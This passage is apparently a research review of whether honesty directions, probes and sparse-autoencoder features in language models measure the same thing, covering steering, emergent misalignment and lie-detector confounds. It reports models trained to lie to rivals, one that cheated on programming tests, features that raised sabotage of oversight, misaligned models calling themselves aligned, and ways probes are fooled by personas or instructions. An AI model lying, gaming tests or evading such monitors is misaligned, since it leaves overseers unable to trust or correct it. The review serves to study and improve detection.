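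The same-trait correlations averaged 0.73. Of the 360 tests, 99 percent passed the first criterion, 79 percent the second, 71 percent the third, and 68 percent all three. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, but creative imagination passed the third criterion in only 18 percent of its tests. The methods often couldn't distinguish it from other traits, even though the average correlation was high.

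Zhang and colleagues also compared the three measures with votes from a website where people rate the personalities of well-known figures. The questionnaire correlated 0.62 with these votes, the situational choices 0.57 and the free-form answers 0.52. The choices and free-form answers correlated more strongly with the questionnaire, at 0.80 and 0.71. Part of this gap arises because the votes are noisy and measure broader traits. But one model produced all three measures from the same description of the persona, so its response habits and errors in interpreting the description could also make the measures agree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their matrix cannot rule this out.

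Contreras studied the models' ordinary behaviour instead of assigned personas and found much less agreement. He compared five traits, including guardedness and verbosity, across self-report questionnaires, ratings by 151 people and ratings by a panel of judge models. The human and judge ratings of the same 25 models correlated 0.51 on average. The questionnaires correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings, even though their internal consistency was at least 0.93 for every trait. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings (0.62), but these still correlated −0.14 with the questionnaires, so noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain the low correlation.

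For responsiveness, the questionnaires correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but 0.18 with the human ones. Because the questionnaire answers and the judges' ratings both come from language models, they may reflect the same picture of a good assistant, which would be a method effect shared by two nominally different methods. With 25 models, Contreras couldn't exclude the simpler explanation that all three sources measure one trait with different amounts of noise.

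*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge whether correlations between different traits are too high. It compared personality questionnaires with decisions in small behavioural tasks, using up to 94 human participants. Scores for the same trait correlated 0.38 to 0.56 across the two methods. Some different traits also correlated, so the researchers checked how those traits correlate with each other within the questionnaire, where extraversion and neuroticism, for example, correlated −0.44. They concluded that at least part of the overlap in the tasks reflects how the traits are related in people. The same-trait correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers spent three rounds revising or replacing tasks that didn't correlate with the questionnaire. The matrix also validates the tasks only for people, so applying them to language models assumes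 that the same decisions reveal the same traits in models.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine existing measures of model output by trait and method. Instability, for example, is measured with paraphrased prompts, long conversations and translation. But the table doesn't use any of these methods to measure a second trait, so it lacks the correlations between different traits measured by the same method that the third criterion requires.

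### From outputs to activations

A matrix of honesty directions differs from these in several ways. Each score is a projection, so the nine vectors and the covariance matrix of the test activations determine all 36 correlations, as with the Mahalanobis cosine for a single pair. Once researchers have the directions, they can recalculate the matrix on other kinds of conversation with little compute, and a pattern that holds on only one kind is weak evidence of a trait. More test responses make the correlations more precise but don't show how much the directions would change in a new extraction, so a margin of error should also cover variation across repeated extractions.

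All nine scores are also computed from the same activations, so an unusually long response or an odd topic can shift them all at once and make unrelated methods look related, as in the alternative solution above. When a person fills in a questionnaire and a friend rates them separately, by contrast, a misread question affects only one of the two measures. One remedy is to have the model answer each prompt twice and correlate one direction's score on the first answer with another direction's score on the second, so that quirks of a single answer can't create agreement. The correlations will be lower, though, if the model is honest in one answer and dishonest in the other.

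Some discriminant validity can also come from the algorithm. In the earlier example of honesty and response length, linear discriminant analysis cancelled out length, while the difference of means did not. If confidence overlaps with honesty in the activations but varies independently of it in the training data, a logistic regression probe for honesty will likewise tend to cancel out confidence. Honesty and confidence might then correlate less for the probes than for the contrastive prompts, even if both methods used equally good data. Marsh and colleagues check for such differences by comparing the average correlation among traits across methods, a corollary of the fourth criterion.

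Extra traits are much easier to add here than in psychology, where every new test takes up participants' time. Kenny notes that five or more traits or methods may ease the estimation problems of the standard model. More traits also make the fourth criterion more informative, because three traits give only three correlations per method to compare, while ten give 45.

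## Whether directions from different methods agree

Two methods can agree about honesty in three ways. Their directions can point the same way, their scores can rank the same responses as more honest, and steering along their directions can change behaviour in the same way. We need to test each separately because directions that look almost opposite can still give similar scores, as the Mahalanobis cosine shows. Most published comparisons test only one kind of agreement, and few concern honesty.

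### Different algorithms on the same data

Some of the closest matches are between directions computed from the same data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares honesty directions found by difference of means and by logistic regression. Their cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model. For compassion, it was 0.99 and 0.98. Honest and dishonest examples overlapped more in Qwen, which makes the two methods more likely to give different directions.

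This is direct evidence about honesty, but both directions come from the same examples and labels, so it is closer to a test of reliability than of convergent validity.

Braun measured how well different directions separate the positive and negative examples of each behaviour. Behaviours that separated well along the difference of means also tended to separate well along the logistic regression direction, but there was no significant correlation between the difference of means and linear discriminant analysis. These results compare how easily each behaviour can be separated, so two directions could match perfectly on this measure and still rank individual responses differently.

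### Principal components and the null-space argument

A bigger change of algorithm can give a very different direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath) compares the difference of means with the first principal component for five traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. For truthfulness, they were 0.08 in Llama and −0.32 in Qwen.

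The two vectors nevertheless seemed to steer the models similarly. Venkatesh and Kurapath scored the steered text with automatic classifiers and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Ignoring signs, it was about 0.1 for truthfulness and below 0.27 for every trait.

They explain this with a null-space argument. A model's logits are the raw scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ that leaves the logits unchanged, so that Jv₀ = 0. Adding one of these vectors to v makes no difference:

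J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

For example, suppose only the first of two coordinates affects the logits. Then (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same steering effect, although they point in almost opposite directions. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many directions steer the model in the same way, and we can't tell from the output which of them represents truthfulness.

The algebra is correct for small shifts, but it doesn't explain the experiments well. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors perpendicular to v and found that the classifiers' scores hardly changed, with an average d of about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the logits did change, which shouldn't have happened if the random vectors lay in the null space. In Qwen, steering for truthfulness moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another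 118. In Llama, the distances were 206 and 121.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further, by 166 in Qwen and 227 in Llama. But a replacement makes two changes, because it removes v and adds something else. If the effects of these changes are unrelated, Pythagoras' theorem predicts distances of

√(113² + 118²) ≈ 163 in Qwen

√(206² + 121²) ≈ 239 in Llama

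which are close to the measured ones. The perpendicular vectors therefore seem to have affected the logits about as much as any random vector of that length would.

Their estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. Activations from 200 prompts varied along only 57 to 63 effective dimensions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, out of thousands. But 200 activations, one per prompt, can't vary along more than 199 dimensions. Pushing activations along a dimension where they rarely vary could also still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the dimensions where activations rarely vary are the same as those that don't affect the output.

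A small difference between two steered outputs shows that the vectors are equivalent only if each has a real effect. For example, if a classifier gives unsteered text an average truthfulness of 0.50 and text steered with either vector an average of 0.51, the vectors look equivalent, but so would two vectors that did nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably changed behaviour in the intended direction, but the d values measure only the difference between the two steered outputs. The result for sentiment in Llama raises some doubt about their claim. The two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, 123 degrees apart, yet the classifier scored their outputs almost the same, perhaps because neither vector had much effect on the scores.

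Truthfulness is an especially weak case. The classifier was a general-purpose text model, which can score how truthful a passage sounds but not whether it matches the steered model's default belief. In another test, adding a perpendicular vector produced a substantial difference in truthfulness on familiar kinds of prompts (d of about 0.7). Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifier's higher variance, but higher variance would normally make d smaller, because d is the difference divided by the spread of the scores.

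The low cosines are also less surprising because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary until someone sets it with labelled examples, as the steering software *EasySteer* (2025) does. A cosine of −0.54 could equally be 0.54. In absolute value, the ten cosines range from 0.08 to 0.54.

The component also came from the variation among all the activations, whereas Zou and colleagues used the differences between paired prompts. It may therefore represent whatever varied most, such as the topic. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports the same problem for most label-free methods.

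The experiments show that a principal component can point in a very different direction from a difference of means, but they are weak evidence that the two steer equally well. The null-space argument still matters for honesty directions because it shows why similar steering effects can't prove that two directions are the same.

### Four ways to build a faithfulness vector

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. They checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, and compared each steered response with an unsteered response to the same prompt to see whether the vector had any effect. Mentioning the hint is related to honesty, because a model that hides its reasons can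 mislead people, but this doesn't test whether the model contradicts its beliefs.

The researchers built a vector in four ways. The first took the difference of means between the model's own responses that mentioned the hint and those that didn't. The second did the same calculation on responses written from templates. The other two used optimization, which adjusts a vector step by step until the steered model is likely to write a chosen text. In one version, the text mentioned the specific hint, and in the other, it stated the model's intention to consider any hints in the problem.

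These are the cosines for the professor hint on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses and templates | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Either difference of means and either optimized vector (largest, ignoring sign) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The two optimized vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The two differences of means agreed well only in the largest model, and the optimized vectors were almost perpendicular to both in every model.

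The clearest steering effects came from Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. All four kinds of vector raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. With the vector from the model's own responses, the share of hint-following answers that did not mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent. The model chose the hinted answer 35 percent of the time with steering and 32 percent without it, so steering seems to have made it more likely to mention the hint but not much more likely to follow it.

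The cosines come from vectors built for GPQA at layer 15, while the strong effects come from vectors built for MMLU at layer 10, so we can't conclude that nearly perpendicular vectors had the same strong effect. On GPQA, the vector from the model's own responses raised mentions of the professor hint by only 6 points, with a 90 percent margin of error of 9 points. The effects there may have been similar because they were all small. To settle this, we would need the cosines between the MMLU vectors. We would also need the effect of random vectors of the same length, since many different disturbances might make a model mention a hint.

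The method influenced the vectors at least as much as the hint did. Template-based vectors for four different hints had average cosines of 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models, at a middle layer. For a single hint, the template-based vector and the one from the model's own responses had cosines of 0.26, −0.01 and 0.80. The layers differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but this looks like the method effect that Campbell and Fiske warned about.

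### Contrastive prompts and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning. They used contrasting instructions to extract persona directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then fine-tuned models on datasets that brought out these traits. Some of the datasets contained only maths problems with wrong answers. The further a model's activations moved along a persona direction during fine-tuning, the more of that trait its responses tended to show afterwards. The correlation was strong for both intended and unintended changes.

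This is agreement in scores, because a direction found with prompts could measure a change produced by training. But each data point is a whole fine-tuned model, so the result doesn't show that the direction can pick out individual responses. Hallucination (making up information) is the closest of the three traits to dishonesty, but a model can make something up without contradicting a belief.

The correlation also doesn't show that fine-tuning moved activations mainly along the persona direction. If the persona direction is (1, 0), shifts of (3, 0) and (3, 30) have the same projection onto it, although the second points 84 degrees away from it. If the second coordinate represents the topic of the training data, the projection can track the trait well even when most of the shift reflects topic.

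Steering experiments give some further evidence that fine-tuning normally makes a change similar to the one found with prompts. Subtracting a persona direction after fine-tuning reduced the trait. Adding the direction during fine-tuning also reduced it, because the steering already supplied the change that the model would otherwise have learned from the training data. Fine-tuning can make other changes too. When Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait direction during training, the models learned to represent the trait along other directions, as Nadaf describes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

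*Personality Vector* (2025) reports a cosine above 0.90 at every layer between a model prompted to have a personality and a model fine-tuned to have it. This cosine compares whole activations, so it can be high even when prompting and fine-tuning change the activations in different directions. Suppose the original model's activation is (100, 0), prompting changes it to (100, 1), and fine-tuning changes it to (100, −1). The two new activations have a cosine of more than 0.999, but the changes are exactly opposite. To compare the two methods, we have to subtract the original activation from both first.

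Nadaf tested more directly whether prompting and fine-tuning act through the same part of activation space. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical responses after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. For each of four topics, Nadaf summarized the differences in activations with four directions, which together define a subspace (the set of all their combinations).

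Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, after which 27.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, even on unrelated questions. When Nadaf removed the reckless-or-cautious subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, that share fell to 0 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the reckless direction to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

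This is strong evidence that the methods agree in steering effect, at least for recklessness in one model. Fine-tuning apparently depended on something that contrasting prompts had already found. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment, which suggests that a trained model can express misalignment in other ways.

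The match didn't extend to the weights. Nadaf prevented the final matrices that write into the activations from changing along the same subspace, but misalignment barely changed (26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction). This may be because later layers can turn a weight change in a different direction into a shift along the subspace. Nadaf didn't measure the overlap between the subspace and the directions in which the weights changed. So we can't assume that an honesty direction taken from weight changes will match one taken from activations, even if both affect the same behaviour.

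### Directions from different fine-tuned models

If fine-tuning differences measure a trait, different training sets for that trait should produce similar directions. This holds fairly well for emergent misalignment. Nadaf compared the activation shifts in three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for matched random weight changes.

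*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues found a difference-of-means vector in one misaligned model and reduced misalignment in many others by removing it. However, these comparisons apply one method to several datasets, so they show only that the method's results don't depend entirely on the topic of the training data. Another method might still find a different direction.

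Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a less uniform pattern when they calculated the difference of means between harmful and harmless responses in each of six fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. The directions from the models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with each other, and those from the models trained on legal and security advice had a cosine of 0.81. Probes for harmful behaviour trained on one model worked better than chance on every other model, so these directions agree to some extent in both geometry and scores.

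They also extracted a direction from the models' assessments of themselves, on scales that included honest versus dishonest. In every model, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction for harmful behaviour. A low cosine alone wouldn't show that the two directions measure different things, but probes for harmful behaviour also didn't reliably predict self-assessment, or vice versa. The models' answers are further evidence of a difference. The versions trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice often gave harmful responses, but they always chose the aligned system when asked which of two AI systems they resembled.

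An honesty direction based on whether a model calls itself honest could be stable, easy to read and similar across models, and still have little to do with whether the model lies.

### Sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study how GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after training on obviously bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

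We can't count this as agreement between two independent methods, because the researchers picked the feature for rising during fine-tuning and for causing misalignment when they steered with it. The autoencoder still adds some evidence, because it learned its features from GPT-4o's original training text, not from the fine-tuning examples, and a single feature captured much of the change.

The feature also became more active in models that hadn't contributed to the ranking. Its activity increased when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the main test detected any misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, although that model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test. These results support using the feature to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. But it isn't an honesty feature, because steering with it made the model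 recommend illegal actions more often without making its answers less accurate.

A separate search in the model that cheated found a feature that is active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering with this "deception" feature made GPT-4o more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have. Steering with the toxic persona feature did not. Both features increased sabotage of oversight and the making up of impossible facts, so their effects partly overlap. Kassem and colleagues also labelled one of their crosscoder features a "toxic persona", but we would need to compare its scores with those of the other toxic persona feature on the same texts before treating them as one measure.

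### Sparse autoencoders and probes

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes to detect lies using Gemma-2-27B's activations at one layer and a sparse autoencoder's feature values for the same activations. The training examples contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test data came from four settings, including a game in which the model tries to convince a user that it is human and questions about hazardous knowledge that the model falsely denies having.

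These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

| Test data | Ordinary activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Keeping a user's gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The two kinds of probe performed similarly, but they were useful detectors only in the first row. Two detectors that perform at chance will have similar AUROCs even if they have nothing in common.

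Even equal success wouldn't show that two detectors agree about particular responses. If scores are roughly normal and the classes are the same size, an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a separation of about 0.62 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, the shared label then produces a correlation of only

(0.62² / 4) / (1 + 0.62² / 4) ≈ 0.09

Two detectors could therefore both score 0.67 and mostly detect different lies. The true correlation is probably much higher here, because both kinds of probe learned from the same examples, labels and activations. For the same reason, a high correlation would be weak evidence of convergent validity.

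In the last row, both AUROCs are below 0.5, so both kinds of probe tended to rate the false denials as more honest than the truthful answers. The autoencoder didn't correct this, which suggests that the error came from the training examples or the original activations.

### What kind of agreement each result supports

| Comparison | Trait | Agreement it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
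| Difference of means and logistic regression | Honesty | Geometry | Same examples and labels |
| Difference of means and principal component (Venkatesh and Kurapath) | Truthfulness and four others | None clearly | Similar outputs may reflect weak effects |
| Four kinds of faithfulness vector (Nguyen and colleagues) | Mentioning a hint | Steering effect, in one model | The cosines come from a different test |
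| Persona directions and fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | Evil, sycophancy, hallucination | Scores, across models; some steering effect | No direct test of honesty |
| Reckless-or-cautious subspace and fine-tuning (Nadaf) | Recklessness | Steering effect | One model; may remove any bad character |
| Autoencoder feature and fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | Broad misalignment | Steering effect | Fine-tuning determined which feature they chose |
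| Autoencoder features and ordinary activations (Moustafa and colleagues) | Lying | Similar accuracy only | Same labels; mostly near chance |

None of these comparisons shows that honesty directions agree when the methods use different data and labels. No published work appears to compare an honesty direction from contrastive prompts with an independently chosen autoencoder feature, or one from a probe with one from a fine-tuning difference.

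Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Moustafa and colleagues' experiment already produces two scores for every response, so a researcher could correlate the two scores within the honest responses and, separately, within the dishonest ones. The researcher could then train one kind of probe on fabrications and the other on omissions to see how much of the agreement remains when the methods no longer share examples.

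## Whether probes track obedience, likelihood or a persona's beliefs

Two methods can agree because both measure the same wrong thing. Assistant models are normally honest, so their honest answers also tend to follow instructions, have a high probability and fit the character the model is playing. A direction that reflects any of these properties will separate honest from dishonest responses in ordinary data, and several methods may find the same direction. To find out which property a direction measures, we need responses that have some of these properties but not others.

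### When the labels can't separate truth from obedience

In Jayabahu's game, a model should tell allies a secret bit and tell rivals the opposite. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the game prescribes. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for "the true bit is 1" and "the prescribed answer is 1" are identical, so training produces the same probe whichever one the researcher wants to detect. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

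Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the true bit. The second depends on the prescribed answer in the same way but is three times as large:

| Conversation with | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) |

The difference of means for the two ally conversations is (2, 6). Along this direction, the rival conversation with a true bit of 1 scores 2 − 18 = −16 and the one with a true bit of 0 scores 16. The probe therefore gets both ally conversations right and both rival conversations wrong, although the first coordinate encodes the true bit in all four. If the researcher adds the rival conversations to the training data and labels them by the true bit, the averages for true bits of 1 and 0 become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference,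 (2, 0), ranks all four conversations correctly.

On rival conversations, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so an ally-trained probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. For example, three conversations with a true bit of 1 and three with a true bit of 0 make nine pairs. If the conversation with a true bit of 1 scores higher in two pairs and lower in seven, the AUROC is 2/9 for truth and 7/9 for the prescribed answer. An AUROC of 0.01 for truth is therefore the same result as 0.99 for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

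Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it always lied to rivals and almost always told allies the truth. The model answered with a letter whose meaning changed between conversations, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter came next. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 in all three. Four other training setups with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models gave similar results, with the ally-trained probes scoring at most 0.056 and the others 1.000.

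Perfect aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and their probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969. This may be because these models never had to work out the opposite of the bit.

The probes trained on both kinds of conversation had about 700 examples, while those trained only on ally conversations had about 350. Jayabahu didn't test equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels and how much from the extra examples. More ally conversations couldn't have separated the labels, though. The better probes also need labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying.

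The prompt also stated the bit, for example by saying that an access flag was set to 1, so the successful probes may have detected information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. In the harder version, a Gemma model had to infer the bit from two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This counts against simple copying, but no model in the harder version reliably deceived rivals.

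### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Prompts that tell a model to be honest or dishonest raise the same problem. The label records the instruction, but we want to know whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common and the dishonest one always calls for a lie, the two labels agree at a rate of

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the dishonest instruction]

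In one of Jayabahu's tests, a Gemma model lied 12 percent of the time when told to be honest and 85 percent of the time when told to be dishonest. Labels based on the instruction therefore agreed with labels based on whether the model lied in 86 percent of cases. They would always agree if the model were perfectly obedient.

This formula applies when the model writes its own answers, but in the blue-whale recipe researchers insert true statements instead. Jayabahu imitated this setup with inserted responses that did not mention the secret bit. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.95 on new conversations and new wordings. A probe can therefore score well on such data by detecting the instruction, without being able to detect lies.

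Probes like these also raise false alarms. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on examples labelled honest, including requests for "wrong answers only", sarcasm and personas such as a medieval peasant. The probes often flagged these examples as deceptive, which suggests that they respond to how a scene is framed.

### How instructions to deceive change activations

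Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. On simple affirmative statements, Llama was right 97 percent of the time under the honest and neutral instructions and 10 percent under the dishonest one. For each instruction and layer, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The probes predicted the answers under all three instructions, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

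Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps its factual knowledge and changes only its choice of answer in later layers. That may be right, but these probes can't establish it. When a model reverses nearly every answer, a probe that predicts its answers also predicts the facts once we flip its sign. A better test would train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it under the dishonest one. An AUROC near 1 for truth would mean the probe tracks the facts, and one near 0 would mean it tracks the answer the model is about to give.

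They also ran the activations through sparse autoencoders and averaged each feature's value over a whole dataset. In Llama, the averages under the honest and neutral instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer, but the similarity between the honest and dishonest averages dropped sharply between layers 10 and 16. A few features switched almost completely on or off depending on the instruction. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction.

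These averages show that the dishonest instruction affects the model's internal state, but they are little evidence of how the model represents truth. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0) under the honest instruction, and the dishonest instruction adds 5 to the second coordinate. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average moves from (0, 0) to (0, 5), but the first coordinate, which represents truth, stays the same for every statement.

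The shift could also come from the wording, because only the dishonest prompt contains words such as "deceptive" and "incorrectly". A useful control would be a code in which "True" stands for false and "False" for true, so that the model gives reversed answers without any dishonesty.

### Fifteen personas that deny the facts

A persona can change what a model says without any instruction to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested 15 such personas on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Five were from the real world, such as a flat-earther; five were from fiction, such as a Party member in Orwell's *1984*; and five were from history, such as a medieval physician. Each prompt described the persona but contained no instructions on how to answer.

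Each of the three models answered 1,486 questions, such as whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as an assistant and incorrectly in character. They labeled answers by the assistant's default belief, so a flat-earther's denial that the Earth is round counted as a lie.

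They first scored each answer in the context of the prompt that had produced it. Every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could separate the two perfectly just by recognizing personas. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, which made the true answer out of character and less probable.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with one other property:

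- Likelihood: the prompt contains earlier rounds of a quiz that gives points for wrong answers, and most of the answers in those rounds are wrong. The model then gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- Persona belief: the prompt introduces a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
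- Compliance: the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer gives 13 in parentheses, which breaks the rule, and the false answer gives 11 in square brackets. Other examples require parentheses, so the type of bracket doesn't give the label away.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high value means that the probe scores true answers as more honest:

| The probe's training data | Personas, original prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
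|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (principal component) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
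| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the seven earlier probes in the table score between 0.86 and 0.94 with the original prompts, but between 0.33 and 0.90 once both answers follow the same persona prompt. Their similar scores on the original prompts therefore don't show that they measure the same thing. Even the two probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions score very differently with the shared persona prompt (0.438 and 0.824), although their training prompts are nearly identical. They differ in both algorithm and layer, so we can't tell which explains the gap.

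On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. These probes usually gave a false answer in the right format a higher honesty score than a true answer in the wrong format. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance, but 0.196 on the personas with their original prompts and 0.000 on persona belief, so its direction seems to have the wrong sign. Reversing it would give 0.044 on compliance, within the range of the others.

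Inserted text alone doesn't explain why probes fail after a persona prompt, where a true answer is text the model wouldn't have written. The researchers also inserted both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. Seven of the nine earlier probes they tested did better there than with the persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

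The same recipe can also have different confounds in different models:

| Training data and test | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false answers to the same prompt; compliance | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| True and false statements; persona belief | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (principal component); personas, same prompt | 0.824 | 0.201 | 0.547 |

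A method that passes a test in one model therefore needs testing again in the next.

### Training on instructions to answer wrongly

The new probe starts from the recipe based on true and false statements and adds questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" dishonest. The dishonest answer to these questions is both obedient and probable, since the models gave it more than 99 percent of the probability shared by the two answers. In the rest of the training data, the honest answers tend to be the obedient and probable ones, so the probe can't classify the whole set correctly by tracking either obedience or probability.

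On Llama, with the same topics as before, this addition raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The score for personas with the same prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.975.

The perfect score on compliance is weak evidence that the probe measures default belief, because its training data contain almost the same conflict between an instruction and a fact. Likelihood also conflicts with truth in those examples. The persona result is stronger evidence because the training data contain no personas, the persona prompts never state the desired answer, and the answers are full sentences on topics from astrology to Star Trek. The new probe scored 0.976 in Llama, 0.900 in Gemma 3 and 0.988 in Gemma 4 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

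Some of the improvement over earlier truth probes comes from changing where the activation is read rather than from removing confounds. On Llama, reading it at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised the persona score from 0.607 to 0.898 before the wrong-answer questions were added. Those questions made a much larger difference in Gemma 4, where the corresponding probe without them scored 0.215.

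Fictional personas were the hardest. The new probe scored 0.892 in Llama but 0.693 in Gemma 3 for a wizard from Harry Potter. The researchers suggest that models may represent facts about well-documented fictional worlds together with real-world facts.

The new probe would probably also do badly on some of the examples that Gupta and colleagues labelled honest. If a user asks for only wrong answers, a wrong answer misleads nobody, but it contradicts the default belief. The new probe is therefore better described as detecting statements that contradict the default belief than as detecting attempts to mislead.

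### Confounds outside the three tests

In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also separated the persona data perfectly with the original prompts. But when both answers followed the same persona prompt, it scored 0.171, so it must depend on something the three tests don't cover. Perhaps a model in character as a flat-earther treats "the Earth is round" as the lie when asked. The prompt about Nora might not have this effect, because it leaves the model free to contradict her.

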